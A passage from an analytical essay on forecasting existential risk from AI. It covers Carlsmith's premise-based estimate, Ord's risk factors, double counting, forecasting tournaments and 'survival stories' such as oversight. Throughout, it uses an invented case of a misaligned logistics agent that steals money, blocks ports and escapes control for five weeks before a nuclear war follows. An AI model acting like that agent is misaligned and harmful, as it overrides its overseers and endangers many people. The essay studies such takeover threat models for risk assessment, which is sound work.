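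The warning applies fairly strongly to q, which is a single guess covering a war, a collapse and a lock-in. But leaving q out of the formula is also a guess, because it has the same effect as setting q to zero.

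## The view that contained episodes are a risk factor, and the problem of double counting

A forecaster can also leave Carlsmith's estimate unchanged and count contained episodes separately, as risk factors. In *The Precipice*, Ord defines existential risks as threats that could themselves destroy humanity's potential, such as an asteroid strike or an AI takeover. Risk factors make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. His main example is war between great powers. Humanity could survive a third world war and recover, but countries at war build more weapons and cooperate less against other threats.

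On this view, the logistics agent belongs on the second list, as something that made the nuclear war more likely. The war itself is counted under nuclear war, and the AI takeover estimate stays at 5.1%. Nobody has to decide whether premise 5 was true. But entries on the two lists overlap, so adding them up would count some of the risk twice.

### How Ord measures a risk factor

Ord explains his measure in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a long podcast interview. Imagine a button that guarantees there will be no great-power war over the next century. The size of the factor is the amount by which pressing the button would lower total existential risk:

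size of factor = risk with the factor at its current level − risk with the factor eliminated

Ord guesses that the button would remove about a tenth of the total risk, which he puts at one in six. That is a reduction of one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. Asteroids pose far less than 1 point. Both figures are in percentage points of existential risk, so a funder can compare a diplomat's work directly with an astronomer's. Ord calls something a security factor if eliminating it would raise the risk.

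Ord measures a risk factor against the world as it is now, where the contained branch has a probability of only 8.1% on Carlsmith's figures. Eliminating contained episodes therefore lowers total risk by 8.1% of q, where q is the difference in risk between a world that certainly has one and a world that certainly doesn't. If q is 3 points, the reduction is about 0.24 points, exactly the amount the branch formula adds. It is easy to misapply Ord's formula by counting the full 3 points.

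The two approaches differ on takeovers that follow an earlier, contained episode, which the branch formula leaves to premise 5. Suppose that 10 of every 100 worlds where the first four premises hold end in a takeover that could not have happened without such an episode. Ord's button would prevent those 10, which adds 1.3 percentage points to the factor and makes it about six times as large. A list of risk factors can include these takeovers, as long as the result is not added to the 5.1%.

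Ord's measure also has no damage threshold. If the $300 billion version of the logistics case puts the same two armies on alert as the $2 trillion version, it may raise the risk of war by about as much, and it would then get about the same entry.

As with q, the comparison has to isolate the effect of the episode itself. In a later update to his book, Ord separates changes in risk from new information about risk, using climate change as an example. People lowered the risk by emitting less than they otherwise would have, whereas evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions only showed that the risk had been lower all along. A contained episode would disrupt the world and also provide evidence of how dangerous AI systems already were, but only the effect of the disruption counts towards the episode's size as a risk factor.

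Ord doubts that combinations of disasters add much risk. Two independent disasters that each have a one-in-100 chance will both happen only one time in 10,000. He thinks arguments about double catastrophes need the two to be correlated, and even then he has trouble getting large numbers. In the logistics case the two are correlated, because the agent's attack is why the armies are on alert.

Even a large proportional increase in a small risk adds little to the total. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1% over the century. If a contained episode raised that tenfold, to 1%, the increase multiplied by the 8.1% chance of the contained branch would be only 0.07 percentage points. A risk factor can do more harm by slightly raising a large risk. Ord suggests, for example, that the strain of climate change might raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics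 by a tenth. Since an AI takeover is the largest risk on his list, a contained episode might matter most by making a later takeover easier.

### Smaller harms from AI

Risk factors don't have to involve power-seeking. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) apply Ord's idea to AI systems that already existed or that developers were clearly on the way to building. A diagram in the paper connects the effects of these systems to six sources of existential risk: unaligned AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, environmental damage, natural disasters and stable repressive regimes.

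The route closest to the invented logistics case runs from cyberattacks to tension between states, and then to nuclear war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think cyberattacks raise existential risk only by changing relations between states. That fits the case well, because the stolen money and blocked ports don't threaten civilization until officials blame the neighbouring country.

They single out tension between states as especially important because it affects five of the six sources. However, they give no probabilities and call any ranking based on the diagram speculative. Counting connections would be a poor substitute for probabilities, since a single war could raise both nuclear and biological risk and end in one catastrophe. The diagram also contains a loop. An arms race could lead developers to neglect safety, so today's AI is a risk factor for an AI takeover. A table with one row for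 takeover and another for AI as a risk factor would count some takeovers twice.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further and treats the build-up of smaller harms as a type of existential risk in its own right. The *decisive* hypothesis is that catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a destructive goal. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that AI causes a series of less severe disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

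In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The blackout does so much damage because the earlier harms have left so little trust and spare capacity.

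One objection is that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but it does little to show that the world would fail to recover from one.

Kasirzadeh places Carlsmith on the decisive side. A contained episode fits more naturally on the accumulative side, either as one of the earlier harms or as the trigger. In the logistics case, the contained episode is an earlier harm and the misread radar signal is the trigger.

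### Why the contributions overlap

A catastrophe with several causes is hard to divide among them. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe depends on whether there has been a contained episode and whether there is tension between great powers. The percentages here are invented:

| | Great-power tension | No tension |
|---|---|---|
| Contained episode | 3% | 1% |
| No episode | 1% | 0.5% |

In a world with both the episode and the tension, the risk is 3%. Preventing the episode alone would lower it to 1%, and so would ending the tension alone. Adding these two reductions of 2 percentage points gives 4 points, which is more than the whole risk. Doing both would lower the risk by only 2.5 points, because 0.5% remains in a world with neither.

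The missing 1.5 points belong to catastrophes that need both causes, such as a war that starts because a runaway agent frightens two hostile governments. Preventing either cause prevents the war, so the war is counted in full under each. Starting from the safest world leads to undercounting instead. Either cause alone adds half a point, which suggests that both together would add 1 point, but they add 2.5.

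The overlap is smaller if one of the causes is unlikely. Suppose the tension is certain but the episode has only an 8.1% chance of happening, so that the current risk is about 1.16%. Eliminating the episode lowers the risk by 0.16 percentage points, eliminating the tension lowers it by 0.62, and eliminating both lowers it by 0.66. The separate reductions add up to 0.78 points, only 0.12 more than the reduction from eliminating both.

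Shapley averaging eliminates the overlap. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation. It removes the causes in every possible order and averages how much the risk falls when each one is removed. Removing the episode first lowers the risk by 2 points, and then removing the tension lowers it by another 0.5. In the reverse order, removing the tension lowers the risk by 2 points and removing the episode lowers it by 0.5. Each cause gets 1.25 points, and the two shares add up to the correct 2.5.

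However, the shares depend on how one lists the causes. Suppose the tension consists of a border dispute and missiles on high alert, and raises the risk only when both are present. There are now three causes and six possible orders. The episode's share falls from 1.25 points to 1, and the dispute and the alert get 0.75 each, although the only change is that one cause is now listed as two. There is also no official list of causes to use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds that the categories used in overviews of existential and catastrophic risk seem fairly subjective.

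Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases. An attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without a particular cause. People with phenylketonuria inherit an inability to break down a substance found in most protein, and a normal diet can damage their brains. A special diet prevents most of the harm. The gene and the normal diet are therefore each responsible for essentially all of the damage, so their attributable fractions add up to about 200%. In the 3% world above, the episode and the tension each have an attributable fraction of two thirds, for a total of 133%, although eliminating both would prevent only 83% of the risk.

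Ord, whose idea of risk factors draws partly on his earlier work in global health, accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that the factors "don't have to add to one". Each figure describes the effect of removing that factor alone, so once one factor has been removed, the figure for a second no longer applies.

The figures can be even stranger for accumulative catastrophes. Suppose five disruptions occur and civilization collapses only because all five did. Preventing any one of them would have prevented the collapse, so each has an attributable fraction of 100%, and the total is 500%. If any four would have been enough, preventing just one would have changed nothing, so each fraction is zero, even though the five together caused the collapse. Shapley averaging assigns each disruption a fifth of the responsibility in both cases. That seems fairer, but it doesn't show that in the second case someone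 would have to prevent two disruptions to avert the collapse.

### Double counting in a table of risks

The overlap leads to double counting when someone adds up a table of existential risks. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 5.1% and the chance of an existential nuclear war from all causes is 1%. Wars set off by contained AI episodes make up 0.2 percentage points of that 1%, and nothing else overlaps. A forecaster who adds these wars to the AI line gets 5.3%. Adding the nuclear line then gives 6.3%, but the true total is 6.1%, because the nuclear forecast already included those wars.

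There are two ways to correct this. The forecaster can subtract the wars from the nuclear line, which becomes "nuclear war from other causes" at 0.8%. Or they can leave the lines at 5.3% and 1%, warn readers that they overlap, and give 6.1% as the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens (the probability of the *union*). The second method is better if readers also want to know how much risk involves AI and how much involves nuclear weapons, because each line then includes all the risk of its kind.

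Subtracting is right only if the nuclear forecast included wars set off by AI. If the forecaster overlooked them, subtracting them makes the total too low.

The same problem arises when a table divides catastrophes by outcome instead of cause. Sienicki and Sienicki don't assume that their three permanent endpoints are independent, so they warn that multiplying the separate probabilities generally won't give the probability for all three together.

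Whether this matters depends on how precise a forecaster wants to be. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his figures are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. At that precision, the difference between 6.1% and 6.3% is negligible. But the disputed wars make up a fifth of the nuclear line in this example, which might matter to a government deciding how much to spend on hotlines.

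There is a little evidence on how real forecasts add up. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. Hadshar and the institute published the results for AI alongside those for other risks. The organizers asked about total risk as a separate question, so it is possible to compare the answer with the sum of the parts. These are the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100:

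| Cause | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Biological threats | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of these lines | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

Double counting would push the sum above the total, but here both sums are below it. In the extinction column, the total that forecasters gave separately is more than twice the sum. This doesn't show that they avoided double counting. They may have had other causes in mind when they gave the totals, and medians from separate questions needn't add up. The biological figures also come from a survey conducted after the tournament. Still, these numbers are not what you would expect if adding published forecasts always exaggerated the total.

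### How forecasting questions assign cause

A forecaster answering a question about AI catastrophe has to decide which deaths to blame on AI. For the tournament's extinction question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI "will cause" human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. The forecasting website Metaculus has asked about a catastrophe "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode" that reduces the population by more than 10%.

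Suppose the war in the logistics case kills a quarter of humanity within five years, and the survivors never rebuild. The extinction question excludes this war whatever its cause, because billions survive. By Ord's definition, it is still an existential catastrophe. The war also passes the 10% threshold, so whether it counts under that threshold depends on what "cause" and "due to" mean.

If a cause is anything without which the deaths would not have happened, the war counts as an AI catastrophe as long as the two countries would otherwise have stayed at peace. If only the immediate cause counts, it is a nuclear catastrophe, because a human commander fired the missiles after engineers had shut the agent down. The tournament teams evidently didn't treat the two categories as separate, since some listed nuclear weapons among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. But AI's responsibility is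 much clearer when an AI system uses nuclear weapons itself than when it frightens people into using them.

The Metaculus wording adds a condition, because "failure-mode" implies that something went wrong with the AI. The logistics agent meets this condition, but an AI-guided missile that hits the target its operators chose would not, even if the attack led to the same war. "Due to" is as vague as "will cause" about the link between the failure and the deaths.

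These are the main ways to settle the question, applied to the logistics war:

| Rule | Where the war counts | Do the lines add up? |
|---|---|---|
| Every necessary cause | AI and nuclear | No, the sum is too high |
| Immediate cause | Nuclear only | Yes |
| Main cause | Whichever a judge chooses | Yes |

The main-cause rule can produce large errors. Suppose again that the chance of a war that ends civilization is 4% without the agent and 6% with it, and that the agent prevents no wars. If the war happens, there is a one in three chance that it would not have happened without the agent. A judge who knows only these figures and attributes a war to AI when that chance is above one half will count every such war under nuclear risk, so the AI line will omit the 2 points of risk that the agent added. If the agent had raised the chance from 4% to 9%, the same judge would attribute every war to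 AI, and the AI line would include all 9 points instead of the 5 that the agent added.

Ord's measure avoids this because it compares two probabilities and doesn't require a verdict on any particular war. A forecasting question can't do the same, since it must resolve yes or no based on the one history that actually happens.

Comparisons between forecasts can also mislead readers. In the table by Hadshar and the institute, Carlsmith's figure of about 14% for his first four premises appears beside forecasts of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. A footnote explains where the figure comes from, and the table warns that definitions may differ. But premise 4 doesn't require any deaths, so a reader who misses the footnote could conclude that Carlsmith expects mass death in worlds where he may expect only costly damage.

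Disagreements about cause are probably small compared with disagreements about AI itself. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions were short-term, so the result is only weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

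### Totals and priorities

A total should count each catastrophe once. Forecasters can do this by applying the immediate-cause rule, using the exclusive branches described earlier, or directly estimating the chance of any existential catastrophe. It doesn't matter much whether they count the logistics war under AI or nuclear weapons, provided that they all follow the same rule and state it. Figures that credit every necessary cause can appear beside the total, but they can't be included in the sum.

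Ord's difference is the better measure for choosing priorities, because a funder wants to know what will change if a project succeeds. In the invented world with both an impending episode and great-power tension, preventing the episode lowers the risk by 2 points if the tension continues, but by only 0.5 if diplomats are about to end it. The Shapley share of 1.25 is wrong in both situations. It is useful for dividing credit or costs between the engineers and the diplomats if both succeed, but a funder choosing what to do next should recalculate the reductions after each project.

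A large risk factor may not be a good thing to work on. Ord worries that people will use the concept of risk factors to justify whatever they already wanted to do, since almost any improvement in society might lower existential risk a little. Great-power war may be a large risk factor, but so many things affect it that one more project may barely change the chance of war.

Contained episodes are a more specific target. Alignment research that stopped all high-impact misaligned power-seeking would prevent both contained episodes and takeovers. If q is 3 points, a funder who counted only the takeovers would undervalue that research by about 5%.

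## The view that estimates should start from the outcome

Carlsmith's estimate starts with AI systems and works forward to one particular outcome. Some of his critics would start from the outcome and ask what has to go right for humanity to avoid catastrophe. An estimate built that way might include the logistics war automatically, since the ruin of civilization would count as a catastrophe regardless of who caused it. But these critics mostly had an AI takeover in mind, and their methods can leave out the war almost as easily as his does.

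### Whether survival is the conjunctive claim

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he argued that long lists of premises produce low totals whatever the subject, because people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each premise a middling probability. He calls this the multi-stage fallacy. If every premise gets about 50%, the total is 12.5% for three premises and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format.

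His own answers show a little of the effect. On Carlsmith's three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. On the six-premise version his quick guesses came to 69%, even though he was watching for the fallacy.

Soares thinks later premises should often get very high probabilities. If the first few surprising premises have come true, they probably have a common cause that also makes the rest more likely. For example, a world that let AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage may be bad at managing AI in general.

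Carlsmith had tried to offset framing effects by restating his argument as a case for survival, which gave humanity about a 95% chance of surviving. Soares objected that this version still lets humanity survive if any single premise of the original fails, so middling probabilities for the premises push survival up towards 63 in 64. He offered another list, in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and competently. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares did not present these as his real estimates. He used them to show that the same cautious attitude can make doom look either unlikely or likely, depending on whether doom or survival requires every condition to hold.

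Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. For instance, a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. The 22.5% chance of survival is right only if humanity cannot survive without all three. If humanity survived in half of the worlds where at least one condition is missing, the chance would be about 61%.

War isn't on Soares's list. Someone could add a fourth condition, that no war or collapse ruins civilization in the meantime, but he probably wouldn't expect it to matter much. He thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. With his six figures, the contained branch has a probability of 3.6%, compared with 69% for the direct pathway. His objection is mainly a reason to raise the probability of premise 5, and it has little bearing on what happens when premise 5 is false.

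### Reaching a safe state

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, made a related complaint. He would ask how humanity reaches a state where existential catastrophe is extremely unlikely, much as players of strategy board games often aim for "win conditions", positions from which they are fairly confident of winning. One possible intermediate state is a world where the major developers have agreed to slow down, less dangerous AI systems help police the others, and researchers have time for a lot of alignment work.

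He thinks Carlsmith's framing draws attention to whether some particular group of AI systems will take over. But humanity is safe only if nobody deploys systems that would succeed, and it is hard to keep many developers in mind while judging one premise at a time.

Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters but thought the wider question was too broad for his report, because it would include misuse of aligned systems, risks unrelated to AI, and merely mediocre futures. Lifland replied that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which states are stable enough to prevent them.

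His question works well on the logistics case, because a world with two nuclear-armed neighbours on alert isn't safe, even with the agent shut down. However, a world could stay dangerous until 2070 and avoid catastrophe by luck. Hostile countries have had nuclear weapons for decades without destroying civilization. The chance of never reaching safety is therefore higher than the chance of catastrophe by 2070, and some of the reasons a world might stay unsafe have nothing to do with AI. Lifland also estimated the risk of catastrophe, at about 30% for the six premises and 35–40% for any AI-mediated existential catastrophe, but the difference between those figures includes much more than contained episodes.

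### Estimating doom from survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) turned the outcome-first approach into a method of calculation. They begin with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways each could be false.

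- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has that goal.

The probability of doom is the chance that all four fail. Each story's probability assumes that the earlier ones have failed. These are some of the paper's illustrations:

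| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues argue that every story faces serious problems and that the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable. They think the chance of doom is significant, "say at least 5%". Their estimate covers a few thousand years, so it isn't comparable with Carlsmith's 5% by 2070. Even a small yearly chance of failed oversight adds up over that long a period.

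The method puts some burden of proof on optimists, who have to say which story they believe. But it doesn't do what Soares asked for, because doom still requires every condition to hold. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question therefore gets a 1 in 16 chance of doom.

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out an opposite bias, in which a forecaster who overlooks a survival story overestimates the probability of doom. His example is a world with many misaligned, superhuman AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a kind of oversight, though humans may not be overseeing anything. Adding an "everything else" story doesn't solve the problem, because people can't sensibly estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

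Premise-based estimates like Carlsmith's have the opposite weakness, because they omit some routes to existential catastrophe. Dung therefore treats them as lower bounds and survival-story estimates as upper bounds, and recommends making both. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, warns that any such model must also account for "state-space uncertainty", roughly the possibility that its list of outcomes is incomplete. He also argues that complete indifference between the possibilities should lead to a higher probability of doom than one might first expect, because of how the layers depend on one another.

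### Whether survival stories capture the logistics war

Suppose AI systems have become extremely powerful, and one of them behaves like the logistics agent. Engineers detect and disable it, as they do with every dangerous system after it. Oversight has succeeded, so this world counts in the model as one where humanity survives. The calculation leaves out the nuclear war a week after the shutdown, because AI systems did not destroy humanity.

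If the war comes before AI systems are extremely powerful, survivors who can't rebuild civilization can't build advanced AI either. The first premise of the argument for doom is then false, much as it would be after a technical plateau, even though it would be odd to call this a story of survival.

The cultural plateau can also include terrible disasters. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system that wipes out half of humanity, after which the survivors permanently ban AI. Their use of "survival" excludes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Half of humanity could die without any of these happening. If the survivors recovered, most people who study existential risk would agree that this wasn't an existential catastrophe, but the model has no step for assessing whether they recover.

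The paper suggests that a forecaster can correct for this by estimating the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity and subtracting it from the probability of the survival stories. That would stop the logistics war from counting as survival, but the forecaster would probably attribute the war to nuclear weapons instead of AI.

This is also a problem for Dung's upper bound. The moderate optimist in the table has a 6.25% chance of reaching the oversight stage and succeeding there. Suppose one in ten of those successes (an invented figure) ends in a war that a disabled system set off. The true risk from AI is then about 6.9%, above the supposed upper bound of 6.25%. Overlooking survival stories makes the estimate too high, but it can still be too low if it counts ruined worlds as survival stories.

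Defining the outcome as *any* existential catastrophe, and counting a world as a survivor only if it avoids them all, would include the war without requiring anyone to decide what caused it. But this definition would also include every war unrelated to AI, so the forecaster would still have to subtract the total risk in a world without the power-seeking.

That difference is too coarse to reveal a small pathway. On Carlsmith's figures, contained episodes add 0.24 percentage points to the total if q is 3 percentage points. A forecaster might put total risk at 12% and risk without the power-seeking at 7%. Changing either guess by half a point would change the difference by about twice what the contained episodes add.

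### How the wording moves the numbers

Experiments on probability judgments give some support to both sides. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied fault trees, diagrams that start with a failure and list its possible causes. They asked people why a car might fail to start. One group saw six named causes, such as a weak battery, and assigned about 8% of failures to a branch for "all other problems". Another group saw only three of the six causes. To be consistent with the first group, they should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%. Professional mechanics also gave too little weight to the missing branches.

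The car experiment suggests that allowances like Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two tend to be too small. It can't show that catastrophes after contained episodes are likely, since a missing branch may have a probability close to zero.

Naming the parts of a category can raise people's estimates of its probability. In a 1994 study, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States came from natural causes. The average answer was 58%, but when the students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53% when the researchers split them into accidents, homicides and the rest. More than 90% of deaths were actually natural, so the split made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes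 less accurate.

So a forecaster who asks separately about war, collapse and lock-in will probably arrive at a higher q than one who asks about all indirect pathways together, but the increase doesn't show that the estimate is more accurate. The choice of examples also matters. Later work by Steven Sloman and colleagues found that naming unusual members of a category can lower its judged probability, perhaps because people then have trouble thinking of the common ones.

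Surveys of AI researchers show a similar pattern. In 2023, the research organization AI Impacts asked one random group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. It asked another group a narrower question, about human *inability to control* advanced AI causing the same outcomes, and the median answer was 10%. AI Impacts' 2022 survey produced the same two medians.

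The narrower event can't be more likely, because it is one way for the broader event to happen. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and medians jump easily when many people choose round numbers like 5% and 10%. Still, mentioning loss of control may have brought to mind a scenario that the general question did not.

People can judge a specific story more likely than a general one, even though the story adds conditions. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave a higher estimate, about 0.5% compared with 0.1%. Anyone estimating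 q after reading about a runaway agent and a misread radar signal may make the same mistake.

### The Good Judgment study

The best test of Carlsmith's own premises comes from Good Judgment, a company that organizes superforecasters. Open Philanthropy, which was Carlsmith's employer, paid it $231,000 to have superforecasters review his report. Twenty-one took part, ten of whom counted as AI experts. Working alone at first, they gave a probability for each premise and a separate one for existential catastrophe. The survey also included an explanation of the multi-stage fallacy and a question about whether the product of their premise probabilities differed from the probability of catastrophe they would have given directly.

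Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. The final results, from May 2023, are the medians of everyone's last forecasts.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
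| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Total as stated | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By the end, the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their low figure for premise 5 leaves a probability of about 10% in the contained branch. Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to them on premise 6, because whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is largely an ethical question.

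The stated total of 1% is about five times the product of the medians. This doesn't show that the multi-stage fallacy is at work, because the median of the totals need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities to two premises. The first gives 20% and 90%, the second 90% and 20%, and the third 20% and 20%. Their totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those gives 4%. That gap is nearly as large as the study's, even though all three forecasters multiplied correctly.

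The individual answers from the first round are more informative. For more than half of the 21, the stated total equals the product of their premises, allowing for rounding. They may have calculated the total by multiplying, in which case it provides no independent check. A few gave totals far from the product. One AI expert's premises multiply to about 0.4%, but the expert gave a total of 15%. Another forecaster's premises multiply to 16%, and that forecaster gave 12%.

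After discussion, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median total rose from 0.3% to 1%. The change in participants may explain some of this, but neither measure looks stable enough to settle what the superforecasters really thought.

They also estimated the outcome directly, without using the premises. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control of it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. This isn't directly comparable with the 1%, because it assumes AGI, which they thought had only a 40% chance of existing by 2070. Multiplying 6% by 40% gives 2.4%, before adding any risk from AGI that arrives later.

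Even 2.4% isn't comparable with 1%. It covers 130 more years, and all of the difference could come from catastrophes after 2070. AGI is also a different threshold from Carlsmith's APS systems, which the same forecasters gave an 80% chance by 2070. The direct question has no trillion-dollar test and doesn't ask whether AI systems permanently disempower nearly everyone, so some forecasters may have included catastrophes that fail a premise. The logistics war could arguably count under the direct question, since people did lose control of the agent for five weeks, but nobody knows whether any forecaster had such a case in mind.

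### What a direct forecast can hide

Carlsmith accepts that multiplying premises can bias an estimate, but he doesn't think that makes a direct forecast better. Some events require many things to happen, and forecasting the conclusion directly can hide those conditions. In his exchange with Soares, he used the example of someone who wins the lottery and, shortly afterwards, gets struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone who judged that story as a whole, without considering its parts, would probably overestimate how likely it is.

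Asking about the outcome also doesn't make people agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A premise-based estimate would at least show which premises two such groups disagree about.

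His point applies with some force to q. For the logistics war to be an existential catastrophe, officials must blame the wrong country, both sides must stay on alert after the shutdown, someone must fire, the exchange must become a full nuclear war, and the survivors must never rebuild. A forecaster who gives a single figure for q can easily think of the war and forget that the survivors must also fail to rebuild. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance, the whole sequence has a probability of about 3%.

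Soares would suspect that those 50% figures are too low, because officials frightened enough to mobilize by mistake may also be frightened enough to fire. The sequence is also only one of many routes from a contained episode to catastrophe. It therefore makes sense to estimate q both directly and by adding up separate stories. If the direct estimate is 10 percentage points and the stories add up to 1 point, the forecaster should look for missing stories and for steps the direct estimate skipped before using either number.

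## Where misaligned power-seeking ends and misuse or structural risk begins

Forecasters who add up the ways a contained episode could lead to catastrophe have to decide which ones to count. If a president used the logistics agent's attack as an excuse to abolish elections permanently, the catastrophe would involve a misaligned AI system, an ambitious politician and weak courts. Forecasters could classify it as misaligned AI, misuse or structural risk, but people created those categories to guide policy rather than to add up probabilities.

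### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, people writing about AI policy usually divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, for example by turning drones into bombs. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in unintended ways, like a self-driving car that misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) thought both categories were useful. People who worry about misuse try to keep powerful systems away from malicious users, while people who worry about accidents try to make systems more reliable and easier to understand.

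But both groups tend to look only at the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced countries to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped cause the war, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect by making missiles and submarines easier to track. A country that feared losing its ability to retaliate would be tempted to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

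Incentives can also cause what looks like a simple accident. The Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake. Commentators blamed the vision system. The engineers had worried that braking too often would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

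Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. In the logistics case, the agent was the trigger, and the existing hostility between two nuclear-armed countries was the steep slope. If the agent raised the chance of a ruinous war from 4% to 6%, as in the earlier example, a diplomat might care most about the original 4%, while an AI forecaster is trying to estimate the 2 percentage points the agent added.

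The structural perspective is meant to complement the accident and misuse perspectives. The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, so a forecaster who treats accidents and structure as separate lines in a table has no good place to put it.

### Whose values the outcome serves

The categories can also be separated by who wanted the bad outcome. Under the usual definitions, as Grace (2020) describes them in *Misalignment and misuse*, the outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators didn't, and an accident if nobody in power wanted it.

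Grace thinks these definitions fail in realistic cases. In one example, Bob, a business owner, can buy an AI system that will make his company thrive. He suspects that such systems will control everything in a few hundred years, but he and many others buy them anyway. Eventually the systems spend all the resources in the universe on keeping 21st-century businesses successful. The outcome serves the AI systems' strange values, which sounds like misalignment, but it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which sounds like misuse. It may also have been an accident on the part of the legislators who left the decision to him.

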